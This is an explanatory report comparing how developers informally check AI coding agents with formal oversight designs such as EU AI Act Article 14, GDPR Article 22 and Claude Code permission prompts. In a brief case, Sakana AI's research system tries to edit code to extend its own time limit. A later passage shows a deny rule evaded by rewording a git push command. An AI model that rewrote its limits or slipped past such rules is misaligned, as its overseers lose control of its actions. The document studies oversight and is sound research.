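# How Workers Informally Check and Correct AI Tools, Compared with Formal Oversight Designs

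## Formal oversight and the everyday work of checking AI

Human oversight of AI is the work of supervising an AI system in use, so that someone notices when it goes wrong and can correct it. In formal oversight, lawmakers, employers and product designers decide in advance who supervises the system, at what point, and with what power to stop or overrule it. Informal oversight, which some researchers call emergent oversight, consists of the checks, limits and corrections that people who use AI in their jobs devise themselves, whether or not anyone asked them to. The two can differ considerably on the same task.

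One example from programming is Claude Code, a tool sold by Anthropic. It is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as files and commands. According to Anthropic's guide to the tool's permission settings, Claude Code in Manual mode stops to ask for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. These requests are called permission prompts. The design is meant for a user who reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

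In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise agents like this one, and heard about a different kind of checking. One developer reviewed the agent's plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong, and ignored what the agent did in between. Another agreed on test cases with the agent, had it run them after writing the code, and relied on the results, because a failed test is quicker to spot than a fault in the code. Neither described judging the agent action by action. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and all were regular users of agents in mid-2025, so the interviews can't establish how common this habit is. But some skilled developers had clearly moved their checking from the permission prompt to the plan or the test results.

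### The overseer in law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, attaches its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. That category covers AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI inside certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also deliver it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things:

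- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide in a given case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
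- intervene while it runs, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something equivalent.

Three of the five abilities concern what the overseer understands, so the list goes beyond the usual picture of someone who can stop the system. The provider must make these abilities possible "as appropriate and proportionate", but the article doesn't specify how often an overseer must look or how long a review should take. The rule is more specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

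According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg compared these two articles with the many other activities that people call oversight. She found the legal concept much narrower, because it concerns supervision during use by someone able to intervene. Design choices and reviews after a complaint are other forms of human involvement. She also noted that the overseer may be an outside party or an employee who uses the system for ordinary work. Such an employee holds the formal role and also develops the informal habits of checking it.

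None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product legislation. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing industry's federation, calls the two groups stand-alone systems and systems embedded in products. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisory structures were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. A system already on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until December 2027, how an employee checks a hiring tool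 depends on the employer, on other laws and on the employee. A coding agent in ordinary use is not normally a high-risk system.

One of those other laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The standard example is a lender that rejects applicants by algorithm alone. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token human gesture does not stop a decision from being solely automated. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises their position as requiring meaningful involvement by a reviewer who has the power to reverse the outcome and understands the case well enough to assess all the relevant information.

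Unlike Article 14, Article 22 thus gives organisations a reason to put a person into the process, because doing so can keep them outside the rule. An organisation in a hurry also has a reason to give that person very little to do. The standard of meaningful involvement is meant to prevent such token review, but to apply it, an outsider has to find out what the reviewer actually did with each file.

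### Approval checkpoints in products

Product designers usually present oversight as a checkpoint. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the system would request permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt or take over at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) treat this promise as a summary of the idea behind such oversight, which is that putting a human in the loop will prevent harm.

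Claude Code offers several versions of the checkpoint. In manual mode, it comes before individual actions. In plan mode, it comes earlier. The agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can then approve edits one by one or let the agent proceed without routine prompts. A developer who reads the plan and then lets the agent run is therefore using a built-in option, but the belief that checking the plan can substitute for checking the work that follows is informal.

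In recent versions, most interactive sessions also start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations. Organisations with the configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. One reason for the change is that users were approving nearly every manual prompt (93%, by an earlier Anthropic count). The formal design therefore no longer normally relies on the user to inspect every action, and any checking the user still does is more a matter of personal choice than before.

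### What the designs take for granted

An Article 14 overseer, a GDPR reviewer and a Claude Code user in Manual mode do different jobs, but all three roles are based on much the same assumptions: everybody knows who the overseer is; the check happens at a foreseeable point, such as before an action or before a decision takes effect; and the overseer has enough time, knowledge and authority to do more than approve.

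In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Their model separates a task layer, where people get the job done with the AI system, from an oversight layer that monitors and corrects the task layer. In their hospital example, radiologists and emergency clinicians who use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans belong to the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits the decisions belongs to the oversight layer. The oversight layer can also include developers who watch for declining accuracy over weeks and compliance officers who enforce contracts. The line between the layers blurs in places, because a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient counts as providing real-time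 oversight, but the definition still excludes anyone who oversees an AI system without being assigned to do so.

The assumption that reviewers have enough time fails most visibly in software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Reading 20,000 lines carefully each week would leave a person no time for other work.

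Overseers' knowledge may fade as AI takes over their work. The World Economic Forum article argues that overseers become competent through practice, and that AI systems take over the tasks that provided it. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing a missing clause. The article does not measure how fast such skills fade, but it cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information that would have revealed the mistake was in front of them. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but it is unclear how much awareness helps.

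An employee's job title may suggest authority that the employee doesn't have. Someone responsible for checking a system may have no right to delay the process that uses its output, or no say over which model the company bought. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, because the person takes the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

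### Four conditions, of which a stop button meets part of one

Passi and Singh restate these demands as four conditions of effective oversight. *Knowledge* means understanding well enough what the agent can do, how its controls work and where it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret enough of its activity, including its intermediate steps, tool use, assumptions and final output. *Control* means directing the work, such as by limiting the agent's access to data or forbidding certain actions. *Intervention* means identifying problems and fixing them in time, by pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent.

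Intervention depends on the other parts of oversight, as a stop button shows. The button lets a user halt the agent, but to use it well, the user must notice what the agent has done and recognise that it is wrong before the damage spreads. The button helps with neither. Even as a means of intervention, it only halts the agent. It does not restore a deleted file or limit what the agent could access in the first place.

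Two cases in the primer illustrate the gap. In one, researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, and a user who wanted to catch a mistake would have had to read a 7,230-word log, about the length of a research paper. In the other, the company Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research and set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit is a weak control if the agent can rewrite it, and a stop button helps only if someone is watching when the agent makes the change.

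Passi and Singh found that builders tend to favour intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. They base this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and on the agent systems they have examined, not on a survey of the market. Passi also co-authored the developer interview study, so the two works are not independent evidence.

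Article 14 does better by this measure than the typical stop button. The abilities it lists (understanding, monitoring and interpreting) cover much of knowledge and observation, and the powers to override and halt are intervention. The list does not include control by the overseer in advance. The Act makes the provider responsible for built-in limits, and the deployer carries out other measures on the provider's instructions. All four conditions also describe what a person is able to do, not what they are willing to do. An overseer who sees an error and could correct it may still choose not to, so the account that Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz gave at the seminar organised by Langer and colleagues adds "fitting intentions".

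### Older ideas about how work gets done

The mismatch between written procedures and the work they govern is much older than AI. Sociologists, anthropologists and safety researchers have described it for decades, and a few of their concepts apply closely to checking AI.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published *Plans and Situated Actions* in 1987. She had filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had programmed the machine with a plan of what users would do, and it could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. When people did something the plan had not foreseen, the machine kept giving instructions for a situation that no longer existed, and the users could not tell. Suchman concluded that people use plans to guide their actions, but that plans do not determine what they do. A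 canoeist may study the rapids from above and choose a route, but still has to respond to the current once in the water. An instruction to review every output before release is a plan in this sense, because the reviewer still has to work out what reviewing involves while doing it. The idea also suggests a risk for developers who read only an AI agent's plan. Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" in agents, where the work can depart from an approved plan without anyone noticing.

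Articulation work is the coordinating, adjusting and repairing that makes a formal procedure function. The sociologist Anselm Strauss supplied the term, notably in his article "Work and the Division of Labor" (1985), which drew on years of research in hospitals. For example, a patient may need a scan, a blood test and physiotherapy on the same morning, from departments that do not consult one another. The nurse who phones each department until the appointments fit together is doing articulation work. Susan Leigh Star, in a 1991 essay on Strauss's writings, stressed that formal models of work leave this effort out. AI agents create a good deal of it. When a coding agent starts each session without memory of the last one, someone has to maintain notes so that the project can continue and past mistakes stay on record.

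In "The Integration of Computing and Routine Work" (1986), Les Gasser described how office and manufacturing workers worked around computer systems that did not suit their jobs. They used the systems in ways the designers had not intended or relied on other means. For example, they might enter figures they knew were inaccurate to get the right result from the program. Research on workarounds began with this study. Gasser distinguished workarounds from augmenting, in which people do extra work to make up for a system's defects. Much of the checking of AI is augmenting by his definition. A user who compares a chatbot's summary with the original document, for instance, does not change the tool but spends extra time because it is unreliable.

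Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as its planners describe it, from work as done, the job as people carry it out. The French-language psychologists André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge drew a similar distinction between task and activity in *L'analyse du travail* (1955), and Erik Hollnagel later popularized the English terms. In a work-to-rule protest, railway employees can slow trains down just by following every regulation to the letter, because normal service depends on their judgement about which rules matter at the moment. An audit that compares AI oversight only with the written procedure measures work as imagined.

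The work of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon offers one explanation of why people depart from the ideal check. "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955) describes someone selling a house who cannot work out the best possible offer, because they cannot know every offer that might arrive. The seller instead sets an acceptance price, sells once an offer reaches it, and may lower the price if none does. In a 1956 paper Simon called this satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option when finding the best one would take too much time or effort, or is impossible. A person who satisfices when checking stops once the output has passed a test they consider sufficient.

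Dhanorkar and colleagues use Simon's idea to explain why the developers in their study relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a demanding check with an easier one. The researchers consider these heuristics necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and their interviews support the claim of necessity, given how much code the agents produce. However, the researchers did not count the errors that the checks missed, so the study does not show whether the checks were good enough. In Simon's example, a bad acceptance price costs the seller money that the seller may never find out about. Similarly, a check with too low a threshold can let errors through without the developer noticing.

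### What counts as informal oversight

Ferris and Bonilla describe a nearly pure case of informal checking. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking in a healthcare practice. She could not review the code line by line. She developed her checks by trial and error, as each failure exposed a weakness. She approved the approach before the agent built anything, had a separate agent review the changes, and tried new features herself in a private copy of the system before releasing them. She also recreated old faults on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them, because, she said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When the researchers compared her checks with four security references that had not been used to develop them, the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

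The operator's automated checks also failed in several ways. Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate events had occurred without establishing that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. She could judge a page on the screen by trying it, but she relied on other software to check backups and audits. This evidence comes from one operator on one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that her methods reduced defects or made the platform secure.

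Her oversight is informal because she devised the checks herself in response to what went wrong. Informal checks can still be written down and strict, as hers were. She kept a rulebook, and nothing reached the live system without her approval. Reading through an agent's changes is formal oversight if company policy requires it at that point, but informal if a developer does it out of distrust. An informal habit can also become formal if a manager makes it a rule.

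Whether a practice counts as oversight also depends on its purpose. Developers wrote tests and divided large tasks into small ones long before AI agents existed, so Dhanorkar and colleagues count these practices as oversight only where developers described them as ways to prevent or catch an agent's mistakes.

Workers who check AI tools without being assigned to do so still monitor a system, intervene when risk requires it, and reduce harm, all of which appear in Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight. Gaube and colleagues would presumably still not call this oversight, because nobody assigned it. Unassigned checks are less reliable, since an organisation cannot train people for a check it does not know about, and the check disappears when the person who invented it changes jobs. At the seminar in 2025, the researcher Motahhare Eslami used the phrase "everyday oversight" for users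 who investigate and publicise the failures of algorithms, often finding harms that expert audits miss. Informal oversight at work is the same kind of activity, but closer to the job and usually less public.

Informal oversight differs from refusing to use a tool. A translator who will not use machine translation has no machine output to check, and may refuse because of pay, craft or principle as much as accuracy. But declining the tool for one particular text because it handles legal terms badly is a judgement about where the system can be trusted, and Article 14 lists the decision not to use a system in a given situation among the overseer's powers. Switching off permission prompts is a workaround, and it becomes part of informal oversight only if some other check replaces them.

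Workers who informally oversee an AI tool are supervising a machine, whereas those who resist an employer's surveillance software are trying to escape supervision by one, as when an employee jiggles a mouse to appear active on an activity tracker. Some jobs involve both. A delivery driver who ignores a suggested route because the bridge on it is closed is correcting the system's output. If the same driver takes a detour to keep the app from recording a break, the driver is hiding the break from the employer rather than correcting the route.

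## Limits and plans set before the AI starts

Dhanorkar and colleagues held their 17 interviews by video call in July and August 2025, each lasting about an hour. They found participants through professional contacts and then through people those contacts recommended, and accepted only those who used agents for professional work at least once a week. Twelve used them every day, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers did not give participants a definition of oversight. They asked what each person did before an agent started, while it ran and after it finished, and sorted the answers into four forms of work:

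- a priori control, which means settings and standing instructions that limit an agent before it gets a task;
- co-planning, or working out a plan with the agent before it acts;
- real-time monitoring, or watching the agent work and stepping in when needed;
- post hoc review, or checking and correcting what the agent has produced.

The researchers acknowledge that the division into before, during and after follows the interview questions, although participants separated planning from monitoring without prompting. The interview guide also gave custom instructions as an example of tailoring an agent, so it is hard to tell how many developers would have mentioned them on their own.

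The choice of participants matters more. Microsoft employees dominated the group, partly because non-disclosure agreements left developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Most participants had generous budgets for AI use. On production software, they usually gave agents small jobs that took a minute or less, whereas Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes models that users can leave running for hours. The researchers also relied on what participants said they did, without watching them work.

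### Settings and standing instructions

Developers usually start a priori control with an instruction file, which is a text file stored with the code and loaded by the agent at the start of each session. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and several other tools read AGENTS.md. A developer might use the file to tell the agent which command runs the tests, or to forbid a particular code library. One interviewee called this file "the most important asset" and described constantly improving it.

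Many software projects have no instruction file for their coding agents, or have one that has rarely been changed. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 public code repositories that had received contributions from coding agents. They found an instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular repositories and 50.2% of the less popular ones. About 40% of the files they analysed had only one recorded modification. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of 2,853 repositories, reports that few projects adopt more advanced ways of configuring an agent.

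The files also suggest that developers think more about getting an agent to work than about restraining it. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports testing instructions in 75.9% of the files analysed for content, but security instructions in only 14.8%.

An instruction file cannot block the model's actions. Its text goes into the model's input with the task, and the model may or may not follow it. A deny list is firmer because software outside the model enforces it. Anthropic's permissions guide explains that a deny rule in Claude Code names a tool or a type of command, and the software blocks any matching attempt, even if another rule allows it. One interview participant kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete.

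Even deny rules can miss commands they are meant to block, because they match the command's text. A rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, does not block the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic therefore warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. For firm limits, it recommends a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach, however the command is written. One participant experimented with agents in a sandbox because developers "never know" how an agent will behave.

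Users can also loosen these settings, and many do. By Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule letting Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode now ignores the broadest ones while it is on.

Other users leave the settings alone. One participant had seen videos about redefining an agent's actions but kept the default mode. Another used an agent that a different team had set up, and did not think the developers who received it could choose the model. Several felt they had little control over how their agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to habit, since participants mainly steered agents through individual prompts and made little use of standing instructions. Participants also lacked information. Some did not know what reasoning their agent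 used, or what happened to customer data it sent to another company. It is hard to set a sensible limit on data sharing without knowing where the data goes.

### Planning with the agent

Co-planning begins once there is a task. One participant had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone with a project. The agent would make an important technical decision in one part of the project, lose track of it hours later and decide differently in another, until the parts no longer fitted together. A plan settles such decisions before the agent starts writing code.

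One participant wrote a specification, had an agent explain and research it, asked further questions, and then had another agent condense the result into a prompt for the coding agent. A second challenged the agent's proposals with questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" When the agent still misunderstood, a third participant wrote the crucial code and left the rest to the agent. Participants also split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. A small piece touches fewer files, and the agent makes fewer decisions without knowing the rest of the application.

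Direct observation supports these accounts. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers at work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust an AI's code without carefully reviewing it. Eight of the 13 wrote their own plans, two revised drafts by the agent, and one asked the agent to polish a human-written plan. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another described a whole feature in one prompt, then told the agent to "do just step 1". The typical developer assigned about two steps per prompt.

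*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) shows the same division of labour on a much larger scale, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of those about how to carry it out, such as which files to change. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

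### One small task, step by step

Suppose a chain of shops asks a developer to let branch managers download the week's orders as a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open. Interview participants described each of the techniques in this invented example.

The developer first sets limits for the agent. The project's instruction file already gives the command for running the tests, and the developer adds a line forbidding new code libraries. A deny rule blocks the agent's access to the file that contains the database password. The agent will work in a sandbox with made-up customers, so mistakes can't affect real ones.

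Then the developer writes a short specification. It lists the columns, including the customer's delivery note, and requires cancelled orders to appear with a total of zero. Managers may see only their own branch. The agent proposes preparing each file in the background and sending it by email. The developer asks why a few hundred rows need that, and the agent drops the idea.

The riskiest part is the database query that selects the orders, because an error there could show one branch's customers to another branch. The developer writes those few lines by hand, tests them with two made-up managers, and tells the agent to build on them without changing them.

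The remaining work has two parts. The first is a function that turns a list of orders into the text of the file. The developer can test it with three orders, including one for a product with a comma in its name, since commas also separate the columns. The second is the download button, which the agent starts on only after the function passes its tests.

The developer has dealt with the most obvious danger, but a customer could also write a delivery note that begins with an equals sign, which a spreadsheet program may run as a formula when the manager opens the file. Attackers can exploit this. A developer who has never heard of the trick will not include protection against it in the specification or write a test for it, and the agent may not add that protection unasked.

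### Deciding what to hand over

The developer could also have kept the whole task away from the agent. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, partly about how they make this choice. They tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, separate from the rest of the project, or boring, as well as code whose quality mattered little, such as a throwaway experiment. They usually kept high-level design for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, although respondents may have interpreted the phrase in different ways. Anthropic was studying its own staff using its own product, so enthusiasm for the tool could have influenced the answers, but the engineers were also well placed to know its weaknesses.

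Huang and colleagues counted how many survey respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents. The answers were open-ended, so most respondents did not mention any given task.

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
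| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Writing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

The researchers recruited these respondents from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and about 6% of those contacted replied. Even this favourable group did not want to hand over high-stakes work. The counts date from autumn 2025, and newer models may have changed some of them. Engineers at Anthropic already called the boundary a "moving target", and many described giving the tool harder tasks as their trust in it grew.

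The rules people use can also conflict. Some Anthropic engineers delegated tasks in areas they knew little about, provided the tasks seemed simple. Others preferred to delegate in areas they knew well, where they could tell whether the result was right. The second rule is safer, because someone who doesn't know a field may also misjudge which of its problems are simple. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior colleague might, and that it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

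Usage data is consistent with this. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, an AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Sessions by apparent novices ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required both a judgement that the user had achieved the goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests. The rate varied less by occupation, at about 30% for software workers and about 26% for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can therefore supervise that task better than a programmer who doesn't.

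The comparison accounted for differences in the type and estimated value of the work. However, the expertise rating depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. A user who asked for tests could therefore score higher on both measures without the code being any better. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

### Where preparation breaks down

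The equals sign in the delivery note is an example of an underspecified goal. Experienced developers take many requirements for granted, including security and ease of maintenance, and an agent may not infer them. One participant in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared the problem to describing a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted a general way to set how long a stop lasts. Adding detail helps, but developers don't always know in advance how much an agent needs. One developer specified the programming language even when it seemed obvious.

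Agents also ignore clear instructions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a simple rule, to begin every new or modified function with a certain comment, across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The comment never appeared without an instruction file, and with one, the main model tested complied in about 60–68% of functions. Neither the file's length (25 or 500 lines) nor the rule's position (top or bottom) made a detectable difference. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 84% when the agent built a new button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, although McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis and it varied between tasks. A newer model reached 82%, but on a different version of the software, so the improvement may not be due to the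 model alone.

Compliance is also incomplete in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned instructions from 268 repositories into automatic checks and ran them on changes made by agents. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. Developers may not notice these failures if they assume the instruction file works, because nothing in it shows whether the agent obeyed. Those who find out which instructions fail can replace them with a deny rule or an automated test.

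Sometimes the instructions conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different instruction files in the same repositories and found different guidance in 16.1%. In the location-tracking project Dawarich, for example, one file specified the program Prettier for checking the formatting of JavaScript code, and another specified Biome. Some differences may be deliberate, but two agents working on that project could apply different standards to the same code.

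Preparation can also take more time than it saves. Engineers at Anthropic described a "cold start" problem, in which explaining what they knew about their team's code took longer than doing the job themselves. One engineer said they would probably not use Claude for anything they expected to take less than ten minutes.

Instruction files spread this effort over many tasks, but experiments have not found a clear gain in correctness. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 real tasks, supplying project information in different ways. The method made no measurable difference to correctness, and the results ruled out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Most failures came from implementing the solution, which more project information would not have fixed. According to *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code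 Generation* (Voria et al., 2026), an earlier experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues found slightly higher success with files written by developers, slightly lower success with files written by AI, and about 20% higher costs. They recommended including only the minimum an agent needs, the same paper reports.

These experiments are a better test of instruction files as help than as oversight, because they scored whether the agent solved the problem. A file that kept an agent from adding an unwanted library would not raise the score if the code worked either way. The benefit of co-planning is even less certain, since neither Dhanorkar and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured whether planning saved developers more time than it took.

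### Formal designs start later

Most of the overseer's powers under Article 14 apply while a system is in use, and a permission prompt appears only after the agent has chosen an action. Dhanorkar and colleagues find that earlier research also mostly portrays oversight as responding to an agent or evaluating its output. The developers they interviewed had often made their most important decisions before there was anything to respond to or evaluate.

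A limit set before the agent starts can prevent damage that a reviewer could only discover afterwards, and it does not depend on someone watching at the right moment. But developers set limits against failures they have experienced or can imagine. A new kind of failure may get past all of them, so someone still has to check what the agent does. Splitting the work into small tasks may weaken that check. The researchers suspect that participants rarely watched their agents because the tasks were so small.

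Companies can make some of these habits formal, for example by turning one developer's deny list into company policy. Anthropic lets them store permission rules with the code so that every developer on a project shares them, and administrators can lock certain settings so that individuals cannot change them.

Plans are harder for anyone else to inspect. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched the standard plan folders of 36,710 public repositories in May 2026. They found 85 plan files in ten repositories, 66 of them in a single project. Developers may keep other plans on their own machines or in folders the search did not cover. An auditor relying on the public record would usually find the finished code but not the questions, rejected proposals and agreed steps that shaped it.

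## Watching, approving and interrupting while the AI works

Once an agent is running, the usual formal control is the permission prompt. Suppose the agent building the shops' order download tries to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. Claude Code in Manual mode displays the command and waits for the developer to allow it once, allow it and stop further prompts about similar commands, or refuse it. After a refusal, the agent usually tries another way to reach the goal.

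*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the same approach in products from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. The agent must pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information about it, and continue only after the person makes an explicit decision, which the system records. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, also has a stricter mode for sensitive sites such as email, where the user must keep watching.

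A record of approval shows that somebody clicked, but not that they understood the request. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them and automatic approval in 80. The reports can't show how much damage prompts prevent, because people seldom report accidents that were avoided.

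The number of approval requests is also a burden. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, each user message set off about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Many of those actions, such as reading a file, need no permission, but on a long task the rest still lead to many requests.

### Skimming, standing permission and no prompts at all

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about permission requests, followed by a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only one part, such as the file name. One interviewee thought careful reading defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

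About 77% of respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look harder at anything unexpected. These rules of thumb are a reasonable way to use limited attention, but they only work if the person notices what kind of request has appeared, and someone who skims may not. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem much more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful reviewers may expect to catch any problem in the finished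 code, but a command that sends a password to a stranger or deletes a folder outside the project can leave no trace there.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changed lines, were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All of these findings are based on developers' self-reports.

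Other users cut the number of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written allow-rules, which often permit far more than they seem to. Many cover a whole programming language, such as Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network just as a shell command can. Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

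Some users who check requests less closely have another safeguard. Three of the interviewees in the study by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention to requests because the agent was working in a sandbox, and one team blocked certain folders and commands in advance. Another interviewee just hoped for the best. No one can tell from a settings file whether the user had another safeguard or meant the rule as a lasting decision. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompt. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference that software can learn from.

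### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It took this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence of that because, as Anthropic acknowledged, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Imagine 1,000 requests, of which a user ought to refuse 30. A perfectly careful reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Now imagine that 220 of the 1,000 are bad and the reviewer catches only 30 of them, about one in seven. The approval rate is again 97%. As long as the reviewer never refuses a good request, the relation is

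rejection rate = share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests caught.

A 3% rejection rate is not enough to work out how many requests were dangerous or how reliably users caught them. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an ideal reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, just 0.1 percentage points fewer than someone who approved everything without looking. In that case, most of the rejected requests would be harmless ones that users disliked for some other reason.

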